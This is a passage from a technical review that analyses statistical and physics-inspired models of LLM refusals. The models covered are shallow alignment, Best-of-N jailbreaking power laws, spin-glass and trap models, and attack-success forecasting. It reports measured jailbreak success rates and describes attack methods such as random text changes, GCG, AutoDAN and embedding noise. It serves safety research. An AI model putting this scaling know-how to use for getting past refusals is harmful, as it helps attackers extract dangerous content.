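Now split a response into an opening h and a continuation c. The optimum's probability of c given h is p\*(hc) divided by the sum of p\* over all continuations of h. Both contain Z and p_ref(h), which cancel, leaving

p\*(c | h) = p_ref(c | h) exp(r(hc)/β) / Z(h).

The optimum reweights what follows an opening by the same exponential factor, no matter how improbable the opening was. If recovering earns more reward than continuing, recovery becomes more likely than in the reference model.

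For example, suppose the reference is the base model, which recovers from a harmful opening 1 per cent of the time, and the reward for recovery is 7β higher than for a harmful answer. At the optimum, the odds of recovery are e^7, or about 1,097, times higher, rising from 1:99 to about 11:1, so the model recovers 92 per cent of the time.

With the same numbers, if the base model opens with a refusal 20 per cent of the time and always continues it, and a refusal earns the same reward as a recovery, the optimum opens with a refusal 96 per cent of the time. Only 0.3 per cent of all its responses are harmful. So a reward strong enough to make the model refuse at the start would also make it recover later. The exact optimum would be deep, unlike Llama-2-7B-Chat, which seldom starts a harmful answer but often completes one once it is started.

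This conclusion assumes that the base model sometimes recovers, and it depends on how often. If the base model did so 1 time in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the optimum would recover only 10 per cent of the time. The conclusion also assumes that the reward scores the whole response and is higher for a late refusal than for a completed answer. The formula applies to training with a KL penalty, including DPO in its ideal form, but not to plain supervised fine-tuning on refusals. If the training examples contain no harmful openings, the loss doesn't depend on what the model does after one.

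### Why training stops short of it

In the example, a model can do almost as well as the optimum on J by changing only its openings. The best such model opens with a refusal 99.6 per cent of the time. It achieves 99 per cent of the possible improvement in J, and its KL divergence from the optimum is only 0.04. But after a harmful opening it recovers 1 per cent of the time, no more often than the base model, while the optimum recovers 92 per cent of the time.

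RLHF is unlikely to correct this because it learns from responses that the model generates. This model begins harmfully about once in 257 responses, and only one in a hundred of those recovers, so there is a recovery to reward about once in 26,000 responses. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports the same limit in training that rewarded harmful behaviour. Larger chat models mostly failed to learn the behaviour because they rarely produced it, while base models of similar size did learn it.

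The mathematical guarantees have the same gap. Blondel and colleagues bound the KL divergence between a network and its target by twice the maximum response length times the largest logit error in any context that could follow the prompt. But training directly corrects errors only in the contexts it visits.

The experiment in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this explanation. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. Supplying four of them with the first 200 words of an unsafe model's reasoning lowered their average safety score by 36.4 per cent. Peng and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning in which some harmful prompts came with unsafe reasoning already in place. The reward depended only on the final answer, and the model was trained only on the tokens after the supplied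 text, so it had to recover from the unsafe reasoning to earn the reward.

Safety scores were 12.3 per cent higher on direct harmful requests and 21.0 per cent higher on jailbreaks than with the same algorithm and prompts but no supplied reasoning. When the testers supplied harmful reasoning, the model scored 24 per cent higher than the alternatives. The supplied text came from different models in training and testing, so the model had not simply learned to recognise one source. This is good evidence that the missing openings matter, at least for reasoning models of 8 and 14 billion parameters.

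Networks generalise beyond the contexts they visit in training, so those contexts are not the only thing that matters. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewarded safe reasoning and early recognition of harmful intent as well as safe answers. Its training included no harmful openings, but when testers supplied them, the reasoning of two models scored 11.1 and 22.7 percentage points higher on safety awareness than with Peng and colleagues' method. However, the richer reward made the final answers somewhat less safe.

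### When every continuation is equally bad

If every continuation of h earns the same reward, exp(r/β) is a constant and cancels, so even the exact optimum continues h as the reference model would, with p\*(c | h) = p_ref(c | h). The rewards are equal once a response has revealed the dangerous detail, or when the reward model gives the lowest score to anything that began harmfully.

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) bases a general explanation on this case. It proves that the training gradient concentrates on the positions where harm is decided and vanishes beyond them, and concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment. The theorem fits late positions well, but harm is usually still undecided five tokens into an answer. A response that begins by agreeing to help and then declines gives the user no harmful information, and Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no fully harmful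 answer in more than half of the cases with such an opening. The gradient at these early positions is small because such openings rarely occur in training, and a developer can change how often they do.

### Ordinary decoding crosses no barrier

The particle in the two-valley landscape has to wander for a long time before it visits each valley in proportion to its Gibbs weight. A language model has no such waiting period because it draws each token from its exact distribution given the text so far. This procedure samples directly from the distribution over responses, as Karan and Du (2025) note in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Dai and Du describe it as a single exact pass with no burn-in (the early steps that a wandering sampler has to discard).

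Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.999. Its first response is already a fair draw from the final distribution, as is its thousandth. If a user gets a harmful answer after 800 attempts, each attempt started afresh with a 0.001 chance, and the system never had to escape a refusal valley. One can still define a waiting time over attempts, but it depends on the probability of the answer and involves no barrier. For the same reason, a refusal is not a metastable state of ordinary decoding, however much more probable it is than the alternative.

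### Two kinds of temperature

The sampling temperature is also not the temperature of a Gibbs distribution over whole responses. Suppose the first token leads to branch A with probability 0.6 or to branch B with probability 0.4. A has four equally likely continuations, so each complete response in A has probability 0.15. B has only one, so its response has probability 0.4.

Setting the sampling temperature to T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and normalises the results. At T = 0.5, the first token's odds become 0.36 to 0.16, which increases the preference for A. Cooling whole responses raises the probability of each complete response to the power 1/T. A's four responses then have a total weight of 4 × 0.0225 = 0.09, against 0.16 for B, which favours B. The table gives the probability of branch A under both methods.

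| Temperature | Token by token | Whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 |

B's response has the lowest energy, 0.92 against 1.90 for each response in A, so a physical system would settle into it when cooled. A is more probable at T = 1 only because it contains more responses. Token-by-token cooling exaggerates the difference between the two branches' total probabilities at T = 1 and doesn't compare complete responses, so it favours A. *Power-SMC* (2026) traces the discrepancy to normalisation, which happens at every token in token-by-token cooling and once per response in physical cooling.

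Karan and Du call it a common misconception that token-level and whole-answer cooling are equivalent. The two can differ even when the branches are less lopsided than here. In an example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), the rival first token leads to two equally likely answers, and at T = 0.5 that token's probability is 0.308 with token-level cooling but 0.213 with whole-answer cooling.

This matters for refusals because they tend to follow stock phrases, while answers can take many wordings. If A is a harmful answer and B a stock refusal, a theory with a Gibbs distribution over whole responses predicts that lowering the temperature makes the model refuse, but lowering it in ordinary software makes this model answer. An experiment that varies the sampling temperature therefore tests such a theory directly only when a single token determines the outcome.

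Cooling whole responses is also hard in practice. Karan and Du build the response in blocks. After each block, they repeatedly pick a random position in the text so far, regenerate everything after it, and accept or reject the new version according to its probability relative to the old one. This procedure does have to relax towards its target, and they warn that the time such methods need can grow exponentially. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that existing samplers miss the target distribution with realistic amounts of compute.

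### Processes that could have real dynamics

At least four processes connected with refusals move from state to state, each on a different landscape.

| Process | State | Move | Quantity to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token commitment | The text so far | Add a token | Chance that the finished response will be unsafe |
| Denoising | A noisy or masked draft | Remove noise or reveal tokens | Chance that the finished draft will be unsafe |
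| An attacker's search | The prompt | Edit the prompt | Unsafe rate of each prompt |
| Training | The weights | Take a gradient step | Training loss |

When a model generates text token by token, the probability of an unsafe ending can change sharply at one word and then stay near zero or one. Theories of equilibrium between valleys do not apply to this kind of commitment because the text cannot return to an earlier state.

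Denoising models start from noise or blanks and work on the whole text at once. Dai and Du describe sampling in the continuous versions as movement through a series of landscapes, from smooth to rugged. The masked versions common for text, however, amount to ordinary token-by-token sampling in random order. One therefore has to check whether a given model can revise a word it has already filled in.

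An attacker who edits a prompt and keeps the edits that help is closer to the particle. If energy is defined as minus the logarithm of the unsafe rate, a barrier is a stretch of prompts between a failed prompt and a successful one that are worse for the attacker than the failed prompt. Its height depends on which edits the attacker's method allows. An attacker who only resamples the same prompt does not move on this landscape.

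Tan and Hong show that the chain of answers a model produces by repeatedly revising its own output also has a true energy landscape, under two assumptions. The reward for a revision must equal the difference in quality between the new answer and the old one. The pretrained model's tendency to move from one answer to another, relative to the reverse, must also match how common the second answer is in its data relative to the first. At equilibrium, the model then revises any answer A into any answer B as often as B into A, a condition called detailed balance, and the chain never drifts away from its final distribution. But a model that tends to revise A into B, B into C and C back into A violates this condition, so no energy function can describe its revisions. Tan and Hong's formula for the energy is missing a factor of two in the reward term, which does not affect the argument.

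*NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and Saha, 2025) proposes a language model designed so that inference is a dynamical process on an energy landscape. For the standard models in the safety experiments, training is the clearest example of real dynamics, because the weights move step by step and can move back. The energy in training is the loss as a function of billions of weights, so a barrier in that landscape concerns how easily further training undoes refusals. It does not determine how often the finished model refuses when its weights stay fixed.

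## Spin-glass basins and the effect of repeated sampling

Although a language model starts afresh at every attempt, an attacker's success increases in a regular pattern with the number of attempts. The spin-glass model of refusals is meant to explain this pattern.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured the growth on the leading models of the time. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and submitted each one up to 10,000 times, with small random changes to the text each time. An automatic grader judged the responses, and the researchers checked by hand every response it flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful response to 41 per cent of the requests within 100 attempts and to 78 per cent within 10,000. For most models, the results lay close to the curve

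−ln(attack success rate) = a N^(−b),

with different constants a and b for each model. When few prompts survive, −ln(attack success rate) is almost equal to survival, so this is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides survival by the same factor. A fit to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

A power law falls much more slowly than the exponential decay expected from sampling a single prompt repeatedly. After 100 attempts, 59 per cent of the requests to Claude had not yet produced an unsafe response. If every request had the same unsafe rate, the fraction remaining after 10,000 attempts would have been 0.59^100, or about 10^−23. The observed fraction was 22 per cent.

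### Power laws from averaging

For a prompt with unsafe rate q, survival after N independent attempts is (1 − q)^N, which falls exponentially with N. The same formula holds if each attempt uses a new random variation of the prompt, with q as the average unsafe rate over variations. Survival for a test set is the average of (1 − q)^N over its prompts, and an average of exponentials need not be exponential.

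Suppose the unsafe rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then

survival = ∫₀¹ (1 − q)^N dq = 1/(N + 1).

After 9 attempts, one prompt in ten has still produced no unsafe response, and after 99 attempts, one in a hundred. If every prompt had the average rate of 0.5, that fraction would be about 10^−30 after 99 attempts. The difference comes from prompts whose rate q is close to zero. After N attempts, almost all prompts with q well above 1/N have produced an unsafe response, and almost all those with q well below 1/N have not. About one prompt in N has a rate below 1/N.

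The same argument works for other distributions. Suppose that, for small q, the share of prompts with an unsafe rate below q is C q^ν. Since (1 − q)^N is close to e^(−Nq) when q is small, survival at large N is

∫ e^(−Nq) C ν q^(ν−1) dq = C Γ(ν + 1) N^(−ν),

where Γ, the gamma function, extends the factorial to numbers between the integers and only contributes a constant here. The even spread has C = 1 and ν = 1. A smaller ν means that more prompts crowd near zero, and survival falls more slowly.

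As with the two-valley landscapes, prompts that the model has always refused seem to become more resistant as sampling continues. If the prompts' rates of unsafe responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a prompt that the model has refused 98 times in a row has a 1 in 100 chance of producing an unsafe response on the next attempt, compared with 1 in 2 for an untried prompt.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) applied this explanation to the data of Hughes and colleagues. The curve for each individual prompt was exponential, which is little more than a check of arithmetic, because independent attempts at a fixed rate always give an exponential curve. The distribution of rates across prompts had the tail near zero that a power law needs. They also proved that if the density of unsafe rates near zero behaves like q^(b−1), success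 follows a power law with exponent b, and that the converse holds under mild regularity conditions.

Conversely, any theory that produces the power law must also produce this tail, whether it uses spins, traps or only a list of prompts, so the power law alone gives no reason to prefer one of these theories over another.

The theorem also explains an exception in the jailbreaking data: Llama 3 8B's resistance to repeated attempts fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the model produced a harmful response to every prompt within the available attempts, so the data contained no group of very hard prompts to slow the average down.

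The power law also appears outside refusals. In the same paper, the Pythia models, a family of open language models, attempt each of 128 mathematics problems many times. Their average success follows the same kind of law for the same reason, although the task involves no attacker and no safety training to overcome. A physical account of refusals that rests on the power law would have to explain why the same physics applies to mathematics problems.

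### Forecasting from a fitted distribution

If the distribution of unsafe rates determines the curve, one can estimate the distribution from a few attempts and calculate the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, did this with a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to q^(α−1) (1 − q)^(β−1). (This β is unrelated to the penalty strength in RLHF.) Multiplying the density by (1 − q)^N only raises β by N, so the average has an exact formula:

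survival = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α).

When α = β = 1, unsafe rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the fraction of prompts that survive N attempts without an unsafe response is 1/(N + 1). With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average unsafe rate is 9 per cent, but 26 per cent of prompts survive 100 attempts and 11 per cent survive 1,000. A larger α makes survival fall faster, though one passage in the paper mistakenly states the opposite.

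Feng and colleagues tested the method on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with three attack methods, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automatic judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which extrapolates from each prompt's own observed rate, had an error of 12.04 points. It gives a prompt with no unsafe response in 100 attempts an estimated rate of zero, and so predicts that the prompt will never produce one. The Beta distribution instead spreads such prompts over a range of small rates.

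Their data also show why the hard prompts matter more than the average. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes succeeded less often than a more elaborate attack on the first attempt, but more often by the fifteenth. The exponent therefore depends on the combination of model, prompts, attack and judge. Hughes and colleagues also found this dependence, since resampling unaltered requests gave much flatter curves than changing them at random.

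The forecasts are usually too low. In nine of the twelve combinations that Feng and colleagues tested, the predicted success rate after 1,000 attempts was below the measured one, and in two it was above. Hughes and colleagues also underestimated success for the most vulnerable models, and their curve for GPT-4o bends slightly downwards. Survival thus seems to fall somewhat faster than a power law once attacks have succeeded on most of the prompts. Biroli addresses this deviation by replacing the Beta distribution with another one.

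A single Beta distribution can also have the wrong shape. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found two groups of prompts, some that succeeded on nearly every attempt and a long tail that seldom did. Their Beta fit put attack success after 100 attempts at 55.3 per cent, but the measured figure was 67.0. They used a different fitting method from Feng and colleagues, which may explain part of the error. A power law at large N is still possible, because it depends only on the success rates near zero, but the easy prompts can distort the estimated rates for the hard ones.

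### A theorem about the safest prompts

Up to this point, the unsafe rates have extended all the way down to zero. Halder and colleagues, whose spin-glass model of jailbreaking is the most detailed one so far, begin with a more general case that involves no physics. Let e^(−μ) be the highest probability of a safe response that any prompt in the population can approach. Assume that, for small ε, a share c ε^ν of the prompts have a safe probability of at least e^(−μ)(1 − ε). Then, for large N,

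survival ≈ c Γ(ν + 1) N^(−ν) e^(−μN).

The proof adds only one step to the earlier integral. If each prompt's safe probability is e^(−μ)(1 − ε), the chance of N safe responses in a row is e^(−μN)(1 − ε)^N. The first factor is the same for every prompt, and averaging the second gives the power law as before.

The constant μ describes the safest prompts. If their unsafe rate is zero, μ is zero and the power law continues indefinitely. If even the safest prompts have an unsafe rate of 0.1, then μ = −ln 0.9 = 0.105, and survival eventually falls exponentially. The constant ν describes how rare the safest prompts are, and it is small when many prompts have unsafe rates close to the minimum.

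For example, if the safe probability is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, survival is exactly 0.9^N/(N + 1), with ν = 1. The table compares this population with two others.

| Attempts | Every prompt at q = 0.5 | Safe probability from 0 to 1 | Safe probability from 0 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.091 | 0.032 |
| 30 | 0.0000000009 | 0.032 | 0.0014 |
| 100 | 8 × 10^−31 | 0.0099 | 0.00000026 |

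On a log-log plot, a power law is a straight line with slope −ν. The extra factor makes the slope −(ν + μN), so the line bends downwards, and the bend becomes obvious when N reaches about ν/μ. In the last column, that happens at around 10 attempts. With ν = 0.3 and μ = 0.001, it would take 300 attempts. A straight line over the first hundred attempts therefore shows only that μ is small, not that it is zero.

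The theorem also covers the case where some prompts never produce an unsafe response. Both μ and ν are then zero, and survival levels off at c, the share of such prompts, a plateau that neither the power law nor the exponential describes.

The purely statistical work had already produced a formula with both factors. One distribution that Schaeffer and colleagues tried has a density proportional to 1/q between a lowest rate a and a highest rate. It gives survival proportional to (1 − a)^N/N, which is the result of Halder and colleagues with ν = 1 and μ = −ln(1 − a).

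### The spin-glass model

The theorem leaves open why unsafe rates should be distributed in this way. To explain that, Halder and colleagues built a simplified language with only two possible tokens. A response is a string of L spins, σ₁ to σ_L, each equal to +1 or −1. For a prompt x, its energy is

H_x(σ) = −Σ J_e(x) ∏ σ_i,

where the sum runs over every group e of p spins and the product multiplies the spins in that group. Physicists call this a p-spin model. With p = 3, a group with J = 2 contributes −2 to the energy when the product of its three spins is +1, and +2 when it is −1. Twenty spins form 1,140 such groups and can be arranged in about a million strings, and in general no string gives every group its preferred sign. The interactions J are random but fixed for each prompt, so the prompt supplies the quenched disorder.

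Responses follow the Gibbs distribution for this energy. At low temperature, nearly all the probability lies in separate basins of low-energy strings in the space of outputs. The weight of a basin is the total probability of its strings. Physicists compare two strings by their overlap, the share of positions where they agree minus the share where they differ. With replica symmetry breaking, the basins form a tree, and the overlap of two strings from different basins depends on where their branches separate. Halder and colleagues interpret overlap as similarity of meaning.

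Halder and colleagues define harm using a "teacher" spin glass. For each prompt, they put the teacher's basins in size-biased order, in which heavier basins tend to come first, and label the first m unsafe. A response is unsafe if it falls into one of these basins, so harm is a property of a whole region of similar responses.

A "student" spin glass represents the model under attack. Without an attack, it samples from nearly the same distribution as the teacher. An injected adversarial prompt acts as a magnetic field pointing towards the centres of the unsafe basins, which lowers the energy of strings near those centres. The teacher's labels stay fixed, so the attack changes only how often the student samples from the regions already labelled. Halder and colleagues associate short injected prompts with a weak field and long ones with a strong field.

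A weak field slightly raises the weight of the unsafe basins, but for some prompts that weight is still almost zero, so survival follows a power law. Under a strong field, even the safest prompts have some minimum unsafe weight, μ becomes positive, and survival gains the exponential factor.

The second regime requires more than a general increase in unsafe responses. Suppose an attack multiplied the odds of an unsafe response by 20 for every prompt. A prompt with an unsafe rate of 0.01 would rise to 0.17, but one with a rate of 0.0001 would rise only to 0.002, and the rates for the safest prompts would stay arbitrarily close to zero. If the original rates were evenly spread, survival at large N would be 20 times lower, but ν would still be 1 and μ would still be 0. For μ to become positive, the attack has to raise the odds most on the prompts where the model is safest, so that no prompt's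 unsafe rate falls below some minimum. Researchers can check this prompt by prompt without reference to spins.

### What the experiments found

Halder and colleagues tested the two regimes on instruction-tuned Llama and OLMo models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench. They sampled the models without an injected prompt and with injections from two automated attack methods, GCG and AutoDAN. They used another language model, Mistral-7B, to classify whether each response was unsafe. Survival fell roughly as a power law without an injection and faster with one, in a way that the exponential factor can describe. They report that the main trends were the same across attack methods and prompt sets.

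For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on AdvBench, Halder and colleagues also compared the distribution of safe probabilities across prompts with and without GCG. The injection moved the upper edge of the distribution, as the theorem requires. This comparison is more informative than the survival curves because it examines the assumption directly. But the edge is the hardest part to measure, because a prompt with no unsafe response in 100 attempts could have an unsafe rate of zero or 0.02, and these rates lead to very different values of μ.

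Under injection, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct bent strongly, while the curve for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.5 Turbo stayed approximately straight. Halder and colleagues conclude that the power law persists in stronger models because the attack is weak relative to their safety training. This agrees with their spin-glass model, but the two systems also differ in developer, size and training data. Attackers can tune an injection directly on an open model but generally not on a closed one, so the field may have been weaker against GPT-4.5 Turbo for a reason unrelated to safety training. A small positive μ would also produce a straight line over a limited number of attempts.

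Judge errors could also explain the bend. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of safe responses, every prompt appears to have an unsafe rate of at least 0.005, and μ appears to be at least 0.005. Over 1,000 attempts per prompt, that judge would flag at least one response to 99 per cent of prompts, even if the model never produced a harmful one. Hughes and colleagues reviewed flagged responses by hand for this reason. The choice of judge matters at large N. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under random text changes, Feng and colleagues measured an attack success rate after 1,000 attempts of 97.6 per cent with one judge and 88.0 per cent with the other, so survival differed by a factor of five.

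A constant error rate in the judge cannot explain all of Halder and colleagues' results, because the results followed a power law with the same judge when there was no injection. But the judge could make more mistakes on responses to injected prompts, because these are more likely to be garbled or half compliant than an ordinary refusal. Checking the responses to the safest prompts by hand would show whether the minimum unsafe rate is real.

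A finite number of test prompts can produce the same bend, because the hardest prompt's exponential eventually dominates. Biroli argues that this accounts for the exponential regime.

### What replica symmetry breaking adds

The power law and the exponential factor both follow from the assumption about the safest prompts, so neither requires replica symmetry breaking. Halder and colleagues first derive the two regimes from this assumption and then show that the spin glass satisfies it. The spin glass is therefore one possible source of the required distribution, and others have no basins. The experiments do not measure basins, only unsafe rates and survival.

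Unlike the theorem, the spin glass gives a specific distribution of unsafe rates. In the simplest kind of replica symmetry breaking, with one level of grouping, the distribution of basin weights depends on a single number x, the probability, averaged over the disorder, that two independent samples land in different basins. If a basin is drawn with probability equal to its weight, that weight follows a Beta distribution with α = 1 − x and β = x. If this is the only unsafe basin and there is no attack, its weight is the unsafe rate, so the spin glass reproduces the law of Feng and colleagues with one adjustable number instead of two.

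The theory is now easier to refute because it has one fewer adjustable number. The exponent of the power law and the average unsafe rate must both equal 1 − x. Matching Claude's 59 per cent survival after 100 attempts requires 1 − x to be 0.10. The formula then gives 37 per cent survival after 10,000 attempts, but the measured figure was 22 per cent. The comparison is only rough, because the attack in that experiment changed the text at random, which has no direct equivalent in the spin-glass model. Treating about twenty basins as unsafe would match both figures, but that means adjusting two numbers to fit two measurements.

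The predicted shape of the distribution is also doubtful. With one unsafe basin, the Beta distribution is concentrated near 0 and 1, so some prompts almost always produce an unsafe response and others almost never do. Zhang and colleagues saw something like this in one setting. But in most of the data that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, the highest single-attempt success rates were far below 1, such as 0.01 or 0.1, and they had to add a scale parameter to fit the data well. This counts against only the simplest version of the model, because a field or a different number of unsafe basins would change the prediction.

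A more basic problem is how basins are labelled safe or unsafe. In this theory the heaviest basins tend to be unsafe, so a model can be safe only if its safe responses are scattered over very many light basins. An average unsafe rate of 1 per cent requires x to be at least 0.99, which means that two responses to the same harmful prompt would nearly always land in different basins. Real refusals are much more alike than that, as the stock openings of Llama-2-7B-Chat show. If a stock refusal counts as a basin, it is by far the heaviest, so under this theory it would tend to be labelled unsafe.

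One could repair this by labelling the heaviest basin safe and some of the lighter ones unsafe. Survival might still follow a power law, because the theorem does not depend on where the distribution comes from, but the exponent would have to be derived again. Neither version would test the claim that responses form a hierarchy of basins, because that claim concerns the overlaps between pairs of responses, which cannot be inferred from success rates.

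Overlap, the spin model's measure of similarity, compares two strings position by position, so it transfers poorly to real text. Adding one word at the start of an English sentence shifts every later word by one place, which destroys most of the agreement but barely changes the meaning. Anyone looking for a hierarchy in real responses would need a similarity measure that ignores such shifts, and the results might depend on which measure they chose.

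### Spins without an order

The spin-glass model cannot represent shallow safety alignment as measured in tokens. Its energy includes every group of p spins, with all interactions drawn at random from the same distribution. Renumbering the spins gives an equally likely set of interactions, so a spin's place in the numbering doesn't affect the results. Fixing spins 1 to 5 has the same effect, on average, as fixing any other five.

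Token order is essential in a language model, as the experiments with supplied openings showed. The exact conversion between energies and next-token probabilities does not explain why, because the spins can be generated one at a time with the correct probabilities in any order, and nothing in the energy makes the first few choices more important for safety.

The model also has no counterpart to safety fine-tuning, because it has no weights that training could change. It therefore can't predict how further training undoes refusals, or why the first few tokens matter so much in that process. Predicting either would require interactions that depend on position and change during training, which would break the symmetry between spins that makes the p-spin model mathematically tractable.

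## Random barriers and the trap model

In September 2026, Biroli proposed a trap model of refusals in which each variant of a prompt has a random barrier. The barrier heights follow the same exponential distribution as the trap depths in Bouchaud's model, and the model contains no spins or tokens. Five numbers determine how attack success depends on the number of variants, the number of responses to each and the sampling temperature. Biroli tested the model using more than 30 million sampled responses.

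### One barrier for every variant

Suppose somebody alters a harmful prompt at random N times and draws M responses to each variant. Biroli assumes that one response to a given variant is unsafe with probability

p = min(1, exp(−α − η/T)).

α is the same for all variants of a prompt, while η is the barrier of one variant. The sampling temperature T affects only the barrier term. Biroli calls α an entropic bottleneck. If few paths lead to a mountain pass, a particle seldom finds it, however strong the kicks. The constant C plays this role in the Arrhenius law. The "min" keeps p from exceeding 1 and seldom matters.

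The barriers of one prompt's variants follow an exponential distribution with rate β, so a barrier exceeds height h with probability exp(−βh), and the average height is 1/β. Both α and β differ between prompts. (They are unrelated to the parameters of the Beta distribution and to the penalty in RLHF.) Biroli assumes that α and ln β each follow a bell curve, which takes five numbers to describe: two means, two spreads, and the correlation between α and ln β.

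The unsafe rate q of a prompt is the average of p over its variants. Leaving out the "min",

q = ∫₀^∞ β e^(−βη) e^(−α − η/T) dη = e^(−α) βT/(1 + βT).

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fitted means are α = 2.14 and ln β = −2.09, so β = 0.124. At T = 1, a prompt with these values has q = 0.118 × 0.124/1.124 = 0.013. If one response is sampled for each of 100 variants, the probability that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.987^100, or about 73 per cent.

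Most variants of this prompt are much safer than the average suggests. The median barrier is 5.6, which gives an unsafe rate of 0.04 per cent. About a quarter of the variants, those with the lowest barriers, produce 94 per cent of the unsafe responses. Sampling 100 responses to a single variant would therefore produce at least one unsafe response only about 31 per cent of the time, because the variant probably has a high barrier, which stays the same for every response. Hughes and colleagues likewise found that resampling an unaltered request gives flatter curves than changing it at random. But any spread of unsafe rates between variants would have this effect, whatever the shape of the distribution.

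When the model responds M times to one variant, the chance that all the responses are safe falls roughly as M^(−βT) for large M. Holding times in Bouchaud's traps follow the same power law, with a glass temperature T_g = 1/β. For the prompt above, T_g is about 8, so sampling at T = 1 is deep in the glassy regime, and the average wait for the first unsafe response is infinite. In Biroli's model, however, every response starts afresh and no variant leads to another, so the waiting times have a trap model's distribution but there is no ageing.

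### Five models and their fitted barriers

Biroli tested four safety-trained models and one base model, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Biroli made variants of each prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the user's words inside the model, which requires access to the weights. The two safety-trained Qwen models were tested on 400 harmful prompts from AdvBench, with 100 variants of each prompt and 300 responses to each variant. The other three models were tested on 100 prompts, with 40 variants of each and 20 or 32 responses to each variant. An automatic judge, Granite Guardian, labelled the responses.

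For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the five fitted numbers reproduced the attack success rate for all N and M up to 100 with a mean error of 0.036. Fitting two numbers to each of the 400 prompts separately, 800 in all, gave an error of 0.034, which is only slightly better. This small difference supports the assumed distributions of α and β as summaries of the data. But an average over prompts depends only on how the rates are distributed, so any other family of distributions that fits well should give similar results.

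The fits also do not test the exact exponential law. Exponential barriers imply that the unsafe rates p of one prompt's variants follow a power law near zero and stop abruptly at e^(−α). That cutoff is hard to measure, so Biroli fitted Beta distributions, which have the same power law near zero but fade out gradually. The typical error was 0.17 in the logarithm of survival for one variant. The data support a power law in p, but calling −ln p a barrier only renames the quantity until someone shows that a process crosses that barrier.

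The table gives the fitted values at T = 1. The effective barrier is −ln q, so a value of 0.72 means an unsafe rate of 49 per cent and a value of 4.40 means 1.2 per cent.

| Model | Noise strength | Mean α | Barrier height 1/β at mean ln β | Mean effective barrier | Spread of effective barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 0.038 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.038 | 2.14 | 8.1 | 4.40 | 1.76 |
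| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.048 | 1.81 | 2.5 | 3.07 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.015 | 0.47 | 7.2 | 2.75 | 1.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.080 | 2.68 | 0.40 | 3.03 | 0.69 |

The first two rows are the most useful comparison because the models differ only in their training after pretraining and received the same noise. This later training raised α and made the unsafe rate vary far more, both between prompts and between variants of one prompt. The base model answers about half the time whatever the noise, but whether the trained model refuses depends heavily on which noise it receives.

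Part of this contrast comes from measuring on the scale of ln p. Suppose noise shifts the log-odds of an unsafe response by 2 in either direction. ln p then covers a range of 2.0 if the model starts from even odds, but 3.9 if it starts from an unsafe rate of 1 per cent. A model that mostly refuses will therefore seem to have more varied barriers even if the noise shifts both models' log-odds equally. But this effect only about doubles the range, while the fitted barrier height rose about sixtyfold, so training also seems to have made the model more sensitive to the noise.

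Comparisons between model families are much weaker. Biroli describes Gemma as relying on α and Llama on high barriers, and notes that their developers used different kinds of preference training. But each model was tested at a different noise strength, chosen to give a median unsafe rate between 1 and 5 per cent, which makes their effective barriers similar by design. The division between α and barriers also changes with the noise. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, α accounted for about three quarters of the effective barrier at a noise strength of 0.024 and about half at 0.030. For Llama, increasing the noise strength from 0.013 to 0.017 raised the median unsafe rate from 0 to 18 per cent. The fitted numbers describe a model under a particular attack, as Biroli acknowledges, so we cannot yet use them to determine which kind of training builds which kind of defence.

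### Forecasting 10,000 attempts

The main test used a separate run on the two safety-trained Qwen models, with 10,000 new variants of each prompt and one response to each variant. Biroli predicted survival in this run from the 100-variant data. Beyond 100 attempts, the average error in log₁₀ survival was 0.09 for both models, so predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2. The Beta law of Feng and colleagues had errors of 0.22 for the 3B model (a factor of 1.7) and 0.29 for the 7B model (a factor of 1.9).

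When M is 1, only each prompt's average rate q matters, and the model's five parameters reduce to two, the mean and spread of −ln q. The distribution of −ln q closely approximates a normal distribution, so q is approximately log-normal. The comparison is therefore between a log-normal and a Beta distribution of q across prompts, each with two parameters.

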